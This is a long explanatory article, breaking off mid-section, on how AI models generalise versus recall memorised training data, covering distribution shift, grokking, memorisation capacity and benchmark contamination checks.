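# How well AI systems handle new situations compared with what they have memorised

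## What counts as a new situation, and what counts as memorised?

In machine learning, a system generalises when it performs well on cases that were not in its training data, the collection of examples it learned from. It memorises when it stores particular training examples, or answers to them, and can reproduce them later. Answering by retrieving something memorised is called recall. A correct answer looks the same whether the system recalled it, applied a rule it had learned or worked it out on the spot, so it is hard to tell from outside which happened. It is even harder with large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers train them on an enormous share of the text people have put online, and outsiders rarely know what the training data includes. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Steven Strogatz and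 Janna Levin in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning determines what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network text, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and slightly adjust the weights after each attempt to make the true continuation more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

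Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook for people who run the later stages of training, divides those stages by what supplies the correction. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers and picks up their form. Preference tuning pushes it towards answers that match a learned judge of what people like. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, for example by testing code or comparing a number with the known solution, and training strengthens whatever produced the attempts that passed. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 finished its training this way. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they used only prompts with an unambiguous automatic check, to avoid relying on a learned judge whose errors could obscure the training signal. They ran the stage separately for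 an instruction-following version and a "thinking" version, which got harder mathematics. The thinking version is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent improvement to these later stages, and to letting models use more computing power while they generate an answer, although bigger pretraining runs still help. So "the training data" has to include every problem used in a model's reinforcement learning, as well as the text it was trained on.

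After training, a deployed model's weights are fixed, and most designs lack a long-term memory that could be edited, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Any other information the model uses must come through its context window, the text it is given when it answers. A model can still pick up a task from that text without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) measured this in OpenAI's GPT-3 by giving the model only an instruction (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance, so larger models were better at using the examples in the prompt.

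A model loses what it learns in this way once the text is gone. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that resolves a difficult customer request one day and has to start again when the same request arrives the next. The paper's remedy is an external store of notes, which the agent writes after each attempt and can search during the next. On simulated banking requests, one model's success rate rose to 1.6 times its starting level when its only feedback was whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. The authors work for a company that makes such a store. The agent also met the same 97 requests four times, so a good part of the gain is recall, from notes instead of the model's weights.

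### When the world differs from the training data

Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a distribution, which specifies what cases occur and how often. The cases a system meets later form the test distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "distribution shift" for any difference between them, and a case from a different range or mix than the training data is out-of-distribution. If *x* is the input and *y* the right answer, the whole distribution splits up as

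$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the part that changes.

The inputs can change while the rule linking input to answer, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in training.

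The mix of cases can change too. A program that learned in winter to tell influenza from hay fever would lean towards influenza, because it is more common then. In June each illness causes the same symptoms as before, but most patients have hay fever, so the same lean would lead to many wrong diagnoses.

The rule can also change while the inputs stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that a word that used to signal dislike can become slang for approval. A program that sorts reviews will then misread familiar sentences. This is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because the rule is what the program was built to estimate. If a language model's weights are fixed, its stored answer is out of date while the input still looks normal, and only further training or a correction in the context window can fix the error.

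Language models cope with mild changes of input better than older systems, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* attributes to the breadth of their training data. Their performance can still fall abruptly when the text moves to another language or a specialised jargon. What counts as new depends on coverage, the range of situations for which training supplied relevant material. Night-time pictures, for example, are a shift for a system trained only on daytime pictures but not for one trained on both.

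### A ladder of novelty

Shifts concern whole collections of cases, but single questions also vary in how much they differ from anything in the training data. For example, if a model's training text contained the line "47 + 38 = 85", new questions can differ from that line slightly or a great deal.

1. A verbatim repeat. The question is "47 + 38 = ?", and retrieving the stored line is enough.
2. A reworded repeat. Ann has forty-seven stamps and buys thirty-eight more; how many has she? The answer is still in storage, and the model only has to match the question to it. Recall reaches further here than one might expect. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a memory together from several partly overlapping passages, none of them an exact copy.
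3. A new combination of known parts. The sum is 4,738,291 + 6,057,846. Almost certainly no document contains it, but every column needs only a single-digit sum and a carry, and both are thoroughly familiar.
4. A new rule. The question is 47 + 38 again, in base 9, where the columns carry at nine instead of ten. The answer is 86. A model that recalls the familiar line says 85.
5. A new kind of task. A panel has rows of lamps and a few buttons. Nobody explains that the lamps stand for digits or that a button adds them, and nobody says what would count as finishing. The ARC-AGI tests, sets of puzzles with unstated rules, aim at this level.

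A system could answer either of the first two questions correctly from recall alone, so a right answer is weak evidence of anything more. The base-9 question is more informative because recall and calculation give different answers. A lookup table can't practically cover sums like the seven-digit one, because there are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, turns this contrast between a table and a rule into a definition. Let *D* be the data and *H* a hypothesis about it, and let *L* be the length in bits of the shortest description. The hypothesis has compressed the data only if

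$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

that is, if stating the hypothesis, plus whatever details it leaves unexplained, takes less room than listing everything. Schoolbook addition passes easily, since one hundred single-digit sums and a carrying procedure replace any number of longer sums. Pure memorisation is the limiting case with no compression at all, in which the description grows with every new example. Compression is not sufficient, though. A classifier that recognises animals by the backgrounds they usually stand against has compressed its training pictures, and it will fail when the background changes. Gan and colleagues also report a more practical test, which counts a passage as memorised if a prompt much shorter than the passage can make the model produce it.

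How new a question is to a model depends on the training data. Textbooks explain base 9, and a developer could generate a million base-9 exercises for training, after which 47 + 38 in base 9 might be a verbatim repeat. The developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, so experimenters have to estimate what it covers. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) did so with 1,500 chess positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. A third of the positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, and have presumably appeared in training text as well. For another third, they played ten random legal moves per side from the starting position and kept only results absent from the database. For the last third, they scattered both kings and up to ten random pieces per side over the board, which gives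 legal positions that would hardly ever arise in play.

Models chose worse moves as the positions grew stranger. They also proposed illegal moves far more often, which is more telling because the rules of chess are the same in every position. All of this happens on the third rung of the ladder, with known pieces and known rules in new arrangements, so a single rung can cover a wide range of novelty. One limitation is that the comparison between companies ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning helped. Another is that Pleiss and colleagues equate memorisation with accuracy on familiar positions, but familiarity only makes recall possible, and a player who calculated everything from scratch would do well on those positions too.

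### New to the system, or new to its developers as well

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, proposed an influential scale of generalisation in 2019. The lowest level is a program that does not generalise because it faces no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game. Local generalisation, or robustness, is handling new cases from a known range within one task, as when an image classifier labels new photographs of kinds of animals it has seen before. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations nobody foresaw. A household robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have this ability. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and Chollet's example was living things, especially humans. The boundaries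 between levels are conventions. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) has a similar four-level scale and describes the levels as approximate marks on a continuous spectrum.

Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those its developers did not anticipate either, and this distinction probably matters more for judging present systems. The usual test in machine learning, on examples held back from training, guarantees only that the examples are new to the system. Developers who know what the test looks like can build in the needed knowledge by hand, or supply so much practice material that the system has little left to work out. Chollet objected that skill gained in these ways hides how well the system itself generalises. For example, a model that succeeds at base-9 arithmetic deserves more credit if nobody at the company had thought of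 it than if a team had written a base-9 exercise generator. In the second case, a good part of the credit belongs to the team, and the model may do badly on the next unforeseen rule.

### Why "interpolation or extrapolation?" is a poor test

An older and simpler distinction is between interpolation and extrapolation. On this view, neural networks handle cases between their training examples well and cases beyond them badly. Freeborn recounts a demonstration by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on a handful of even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

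*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard definition of interpolation, in which a new point must lie inside the convex hull of the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched round them. A point is outside if it goes further than every training point in any direction. When each example has only two measurements, there are few such directions, but with hundreds there is nearly always one. According to a 1988 theorem, if points are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, keeping new points inside the hull takes roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ training examples. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

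Real pictures behave the same way. When Balestriero and colleagues kept a random ten of the 512 numbers with which a trained network summarises an image, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull. With thirty numbers, the share dropped to 14% for handwritten digits and to 1% or less for photographs. Image classifiers do very well on such test sets, so if falling outside the hull counts as extrapolation, extrapolation is ordinary and is a poor guide to difficulty. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lies outside the hull, but on average only by a tenth of the hull's diameter.

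Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that this measurement is made in the wrong space. A village halfway along a curved coast road is between the towns at either end, but it is not on the straight line that joins them on a map. Natural images may likewise occupy a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last internal layer of several image classifiers and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

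Freeborn thinks each side is probably right about its own space, which seems correct. But the same reply contains a more useful finding. When Bonnasse-Gahot used sixteen dimensions, about half of the test images fell outside the boundary, so it was possible to test whether being inside made a correct answer more likely. Being inside did not reliably help. Distance to the nearest training example predicted success much better. These were small image classifiers, and there is no agreed measure of distance for a question put to a language model ("47 + 38" and "47 + 38 in base 9" differ by a few characters but have different answers). Still, the result is a reason to ask how far a case is from the training data, and in what respect, rather than which side of a boundary it falls on.

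### Why memorising is often the right thing to do

AI systems still need to memorise, because many facts don't follow from any rule. Nobody can deduce the capital of Australia or the boiling point of ethanol from general principles in the time a question allows, and a system that stored no such facts would be useless for most of what people ask. Recall is also fast, and it is reliable when the situation is the same as before. Freeborn also accepts the use of lookup tables in narrow domains.

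People rely on memory constantly. Children memorise the multiplication table so they don't have to add seven eights each time, and chess players study openings because the first dozen moves have been played thousands of times and others have already found good replies. A single answer can also combine recall with generalisation. Someone adding two seven-digit numbers on paper remembers that 8 + 7 = 15 and how to carry, then applies both to a sum that perhaps nobody has written down before. Memory does harm when the rule has changed but a person still uses the old answer, as when a British visitor to Paris looks right before stepping into the street, although the nearest traffic comes from the left.

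## How does a neural network come to hold facts, and how does it come to hold rules?

A neural network learns facts and rules in the same way, through small adjustments to the same weights. Whether it learns a fact or a rule depends on what the training examples look like, how much capacity the network has and how long training lasts.

### Why an accurate learner has to store rare cases

Memorisation is useful for more than facts that follow from no rule. In a 2020 paper subtitled "A Short Tale about a Long Tail", the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner must memorise some of its training examples to be accurate on new ones.

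In real data, a few kinds of case are very common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Suppose someone trains a program on 10,000 photographs of birds. Thousands show sparrows and pigeons, but 500 species appear only once and 250 only twice. With a single photograph of a species, the program has no pattern to extract and can't distinguish a rare bird from a mislabelled common one, so it can only store the example or ignore it.

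Ignoring it is expensive. Statisticians have a standard estimate, the Good–Turing formula, for the share of future cases that will come from kinds seen exactly once. If $N$ is the number of examples and $N_2$ the number of kinds seen twice, the share is about

$$\frac{2N_2}{N} = \frac{2 \times 250}{10{,}000} = 5\%.$$

A program that ignores single examples may get one new photograph in twenty wrong. A program that stores them will get many of these right, because a second picture of a rare species probably looks more like the first than like anything else in the collection. Storing a few wrong labels does little harm, since each one affects only the pictures that closely resemble the mislabelled one. The benefit depends on many species being rare. With ten species and a thousand good photographs of each, storing individual pictures would barely help.

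### How much a network can store

One way to measure a network's capacity is to train it on labels chosen at random. No rule predicts a random label, so the network must have stored every label it can return reliably. In the 1980s, physicists calculated this capacity for the simplest network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. It can store two random yes-or-no labels, or two bits, per weight. John Morris and colleagues studied the same question in language models in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025).

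A rough calculation shows how much larger a training text can be than what a model can store. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and stores two bits per weight, as a perceptron can. It then holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A training text of a trillion words, at ten bits a word (which assumes good compression), comes to 10 trillion bits, 625 times what the model can hold. The true figure for language models may not be two bits per weight, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the developers keep each weight as a 16-bit number, the model can't hold more than 128 billion bits, and the text is still 78 times too big.

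The network therefore keeps only a small part of its training text word for word, and repetition strongly influences which part. The survey by Gan and colleagues describes experiments in which models retrained without duplicate passages leaked much less of their training data. It also reports that the number of facts a model can hold grows linearly with its size, while further passes through the data bring diminishing returns. This fits awkwardly with Feldman's argument that the facts an accurate learner most needs to store individually are those that appear once, because these are probably also the facts a language model is most likely to miss.

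### From a table to a rule

A rule takes less room than a list of its cases, so a network too small to hold the list may still fit the data by learning the rule. But a network with plenty of room sometimes memorises the list first and learns the rule much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. Accuracy on the training examples reaches its maximum early, while accuracy on held-back examples stays poor for a long time and then suddenly improves.

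The standard example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. With *p* numbers on the clock there are *p*² possible sums, and the experimenter trains a small network on some of them and holds back the rest. At first the network stores the answers to the training sums and does little better than guessing on the others, because a stored answer to 9 + 5 doesn't help with 7 + 8. If training continues long enough, the network starts to get the held-back sums right too.

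By then it is using trigonometry. Each number becomes an angle, just as each hour is a position of the hour hand. With $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number *k*, the network represents *a* by $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, represents *b* in the same way, and combines them through the school identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

with a matching identity for the sine. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

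$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Each cosine equals 1, its highest possible value, when *c* is the correct answer. The network uses several values of *k* because a single wave gives neighbouring answers similar scores. For 9 + 5 on the twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, the correct answer 2 scores 1 and the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87. If we add the wave for *k* = 5, the correct answer scores 2, 3 scores 0, and no wrong answer scores above 1.

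Neel Nanda and colleagues found this rule in 2023 by examining the internal workings of a trained network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A network that turns numbers into angles must have internal quantities that rise and fall in regular waves as the input moves round the clock. There is no reason to expect such waves in a table of stored answers.

The network can keep changing after its training score is perfect. The usual explanation is that training also penalises large weights. A handful of waves can produce the same answers as a long table while using smaller weights, so the penalty keeps pushing the network towards the rule.

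Clock arithmetic is a toy problem, but *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that report grokking in the pretraining and fine-tuning of large models too. A rule can also come first. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Summerfield (2026) gave people and networks a standard laboratory task and found that both tended to begin with a rule that was too simple for the data and had difficulty getting past it. Teaching simple cases before complex ones helped both, most of all when they had already practised on simple tasks. The order may depend on how easy the rule is to find. The trigonometric rule is hard to reach by small adjustments, so the network memorises the answers first, whereas a crude rule that covers most cases is easy to reach, so the network learns the exceptions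 later.

### When one network can hold a rule and its exceptions

Forming English past tenses requires both rules and facts. *Jump* becomes *jumped* by rule, but speakers have to remember that *go* becomes *went*. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduced the problem of learning both to a form simple enough to solve mathematically.

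Each training example in their model is a list *x* of *d* random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule,

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(w_\star \cdot x),$$

where $w_\star$ is a fixed set of weights that the learner never sees. For a fraction ε of the examples, a coin toss decides the label, and these are the "facts". The learner doesn't find out which labels are which. Afterwards it has to return the coin-toss labels for the examples it trained on, and apply the rule to examples it has never met. During training, then, the facts look exactly like errors in the data, and they count as facts only because the experimenter asks for them back.

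A perceptron can't do both well, because it has only as many weights as the rule itself. If it found the rule exactly, it would return the wrong label for half the facts, since a coin toss agrees with the rule half the time. If it shifts its weights to fit the facts, it damages the rule. (When every label is a coin toss, the model turns into the older capacity problem, with its limit of two labels per weight.)

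Learners with far more capacity than the rule needs can escape the compromise. Farné and colleagues analysed a family of learners that predict by comparing an input with every training example. If ρ measures similarity, with 1 for identical inputs and values near 0 for unrelated ones, a simple version of the comparison is

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2.$$

The model learns the rule through the first term and memorises facts through the second. Two unrelated lists of 10,000 random numbers typically have a similarity, ρ, of about 0.01, positive or negative. In the first term, thousands of training examples each contribute a little evidence about the rule, which adds up to a useful prediction. The second term squares 0.01 to 0.0001, so it adds almost nothing for a new input. For an input from the training data, however, ρ is 1 and the second term has its full effect. Each stored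 fact therefore strongly affects the prediction for its own input and barely changes predictions for others.

The right balance between the terms depends on how many facts there are. When training minimises squared error, it is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1,$$

which is about 0.94 when one example in ten is a fact and 1.45 when one in five is. The amount of data makes no difference. At this balance, the learner recalls every fact and also applies the rule as well as any learner of its kind can. If the memory term is larger, the learner still recalls everything but gets worse at the rule. If it is smaller, the learner does best on the rule only with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty makes it lose some of the facts. For one case with a tenth of the examples as facts, the best achievable error on new cases was 20.8%, while the theoretical minimum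 for any method was 20.1%.

These learners use large amounts of data inefficiently, though. Quadrupling the number of examples only halves their error, while an ideal learner would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues, who published the work in *Physical Review X* in November 2026, do not determine whether a network could reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

The mathematics also covers only learners whose way of representing inputs is fixed in advance, whereas real networks learn their own. The paper tests what difference this makes by training networks on 6,144 small photographs. Cats had one label and dogs the other, which was the rule, and 1,228 cars had labels assigned at random. With a fixed, random representation, the network failed to recall the labels of a substantial fraction of the cars at the setting that best distinguished new cats from new dogs. A two-layer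 network that learned its representation forgot fewer. A four-layer network recalled every car's label at its best setting for cats and dogs. The paper notes that this doesn't show the extra layers were responsible. But the old view that memorising must come at the expense of generalising seems to be wrong for networks with spare capacity and learned representations.

### Facts that a model holds but can't use

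A language model can remember a fact without being able to use it. An early example is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learned "A is B" often failed to produce A when the question started from B. The way language models learn helps explain this. Training on the sentence "The mayor of Port Ellery is Ann Pell" makes "Ann Pell" more probable after the first part of the sentence, but it doesn't directly make "the mayor of Port Ellery" more probable after "Ann Pell is". Developers can avoid the problem for a particular fact by including both orders in the training text. The curse applies to facts the model has to retrieve from its weights; if the sentence is in its context window, the model can find the answer there. In 2026, Dai and colleagues still listed the curse among the ways in which models remember things without being able to use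 them.

Their own experiment tested a more demanding use of facts. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database, checked that six open models (with 1 to 8 billion weights) could recall hardly any of them, and fine-tuned the models until they could. Two of the facts were that the protein IGFBP3 is present in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked the models which drug targets the proteins present in embryos, which requires chaining the two facts together. The models recalled between 97% and 99.8% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the chained questions. They scored 77% to 98% when they had to find something that two facts had in common, but the right answer was then often one they had already learned to give.

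The explanation that Dai and colleagues propose concerns where in the network a fact sits. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and it seems to combine facts mainly in the middle ones. New facts are available in early or late layers, which is good enough for direct recall, but they don't reach the middle layers in a usable form. To test this, the researchers copied the model's internal representation of a name from one layer and inserted it at another, without adding any new information. For the three Qwen2.5 models on the biomedical facts, the share of chained questions answered correctly was:

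| Model size | No help | Step-by-step prompt | Copy from an unrelated fact | Copy of the right representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion weights | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7 billion weights | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The last column is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the most effective pair of layers after the fact. Even so, the network clearly contained the information in many of the cases where the model failed. The researchers also used this explanation to design a training method that pulls the representation in a middle layer towards the one in a later layer. It increased correct answers to chained questions by about 95% in relative terms for two Qwen models and about 20% for two Llama models, with no loss of recall.

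Ordinary fine-tuning tends to stall once the model can recall the facts, because almost no training error is left to drive further change. In the clock-arithmetic case, the penalty on large weights keeps changing the network after this point.

The table also suggests that the problem may be smaller for stronger models, since the advantage of copying over a step-by-step prompt shrinks from 31 percentage points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. A model that writes down "IGFBP3" has turned one hard question into two easy ones, and reasoning models get a lot of training in writing down intermediate steps. But the step-by-step prompt doesn't help with every kind of question. It nearly halved the 7-billion-weight model's score on questions about what two facts have in common. These models also learned the facts in brief fine-tuning, whereas pretraining presents an important fact many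 times and in many contexts.

### Which training documents an answer depends on

Laura Ruis and colleagues approached the difference between facts and rules from the side of the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they used influence functions, which estimate how much more or less probable an answer would become if a given document had counted slightly more in training. Let $g_d$ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make document *d* more probable, and $g_q$ the direction that would make answer *q* more probable. The influence is then approximately

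$$g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_d,$$

where *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. If the two directions agree, after this correction, the document supported the answer.

The influential documents for factual questions tended to contain the fact itself, while those for reasoning questions, such as mathematical problems, tended to show a procedure for solving that type of problem, such as a worked solution with different numbers or some code. If a model had merely looked up its mathematical answers, it should have depended on documents containing those answers. The finding is therefore evidence that even 2024 models drew something general from their examples. It is weaker evidence of how widely they can apply what they learned, because a procedure picked up from worked solutions may still work only on problems that resemble them. Influence functions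 are also approximations, since nobody can retrain a large model without each document in turn to check them.

### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest puzzles

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses a small model to show that a learned procedure can work across a wide range of cases and still fail in some. The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, with the starting board first, then the tile that moves at each step, then a full stop when the puzzle is solved. He generated a million random boards, solved them all with an ordinary algorithm, and trained a small language model from scratch on only the resulting sentences.

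The model then solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test puzzles it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played, and it solved two of the other four in a different way. The model had generalised by any ordinary definition. It can't have memorised the answers, because the test boards were not in the training data and a million boards is only about 0.00001% of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements.

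Bhatia then gave it a board one move away from the solution. It played a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only needed to produce the full stop. It assigned more than 97% probability to its first wrong moves, so its probabilities gave no sign of the errors.

The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards most likely include none. Every training solution does pass through a board one move from the end, so the model was trained on a million examples of how to finish, but these came after a long series of earlier moves and practically never as starting positions. The procedure it learned apparently depends on those earlier moves. It matches the real rules of the puzzle where the training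 data is dense, but elsewhere it can get even the legal moves wrong.

As Bhatia points out, people show the opposite pattern, since anyone who can solve a hard 15-puzzle can solve an easy one. People also usually meet the easy ones first. Adding some nearly solved boards to the training data would probably fix this fault, but someone has to know to include them. Bhatia could tell they were missing because computer scientists had already counted how many of the puzzle's ten trillion arrangements lie at each distance from the solution. Nobody has done anything comparable for the situations that a chat assistant might face.

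## How much of a test score can be recall?

Nobody can list every situation a chat assistant might face, so developers test it on a sample, usually a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Its scores are good evidence of generalisation only if the questions are new to the model. Sometimes the training data includes test questions, answers or close copies of them, and researchers call this contamination.

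*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways that test material gets into a model's training data. Developers collect web pages that include the test itself. They also collect blog posts, lecture notes and worked solutions that discuss its questions. They fine-tune on sets of sample questions that contain copied test items. Some add the test on purpose to raise their model's ranking. Some benchmarks also consist of material that was public before the test existed, such as fixes to open-source software.

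In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The reinforcement-learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

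### Searching for the text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the wording of the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Such a search misses training examples that have the same content in different words. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

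Spiesberger and colleagues looked for these "semantic duplicates" in 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, picked out the passages closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether they matched. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a harder programming test. No single filter that developers normally use removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

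Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so they search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but the sample had only nine philosophy questions. Pages found this way may not be in a model's training data, and the search will miss many pages that are.

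Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about 4 percentage points to MMLU scores. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04).

### Asking the model to fill a gap

Another check needs only access to the model. The researcher hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is correct, and asks for the hidden one. The model can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so if it supplies that wording, the question was probably in its training data.

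Reddy and Karmakar tried this on six models from 2024 and early 2025. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly for 14.2% of questions and got at least half of its words for 45.8%. In a second task, they correctly supplied a word missing from the question itself 47.4% of the time. If a question counts as memorised when a model passed either task, 72.5% of the questions were memorised.

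That figure is probably far too high. A reader can often guess a missing word in a sentence they have never seen, and if the visible options are Mercury, Venus and Mars, the hidden one is likely to be another planet. The method can also miss contamination, because a model that learned from a reworded copy never saw the exact wording it is asked to reproduce.

### Changing the wording

If a model answers by matching a familiar question, rewording that question should lower its accuracy. The task has to stay the same when the wording changes, unlike in experiments that change a rule, such as doing arithmetic in base 9.

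Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of 100 MMLU questions. One used different words, and the other described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the first version and 54.5% on the second, a drop of 7.0 points. There are several reasons not to attribute all of this to memory:

- An indirect description adds a step of reasoning, so the question may simply be harder.
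- GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on its own rewordings than on the originals, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B did more than 13 points worse. The author of a rewording seems to matter.
- The paper's averages disagree. The drop is 7.0 points when averaged over models but 11.5 when averaged over subjects.
- DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, when guessing among four options gives 25%. Something probably went wrong in collecting its answers, and a model that is already near chance has little accuracy to lose.

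Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used the same idea on a larger scale, with eight open models for programming and 19 benchmarks. They paraphrased the instructions or renamed variables in the code, in steps of increasing strength. If $m_k$ is the model's average performance at step *k*, its sensitivity is the largest drop from one step to the next:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k\,(m_k - m_{k+1}).$$

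A sudden collapse after a small change suggests memorisation, while a gradual decline suggests that the model has learned something more general.

The model StarCoder had the highest sensitivity on the code-writing tests, about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark. This is a useful check on the method because StarCoder was trained on APPS. But it was also trained on CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and its sensitivity showed no comparable jump there.

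Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspected of contamination. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair tests, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this material, or that they may have seen the same examples so many times that they recognise them even after small changes. High sensitivity is also ambiguous, because it can come from a gap in the model's knowledge. So I'd treat sensitivity as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not as a measure of how much a model has memorised.

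A more general worry is that researchers validated many detection methods on traditional benchmarks, while developers were judging their best models on harder tests of mathematics and programming, according to *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024).

### Writing new questions

A held-out test uses questions that are private or newer than the model's training data, so there is no need to detect copies. The best-known example compared new questions with GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024, the top models scored over 95% on GSM8k. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k.

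The comparison is only fair if both sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and then tested the match. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

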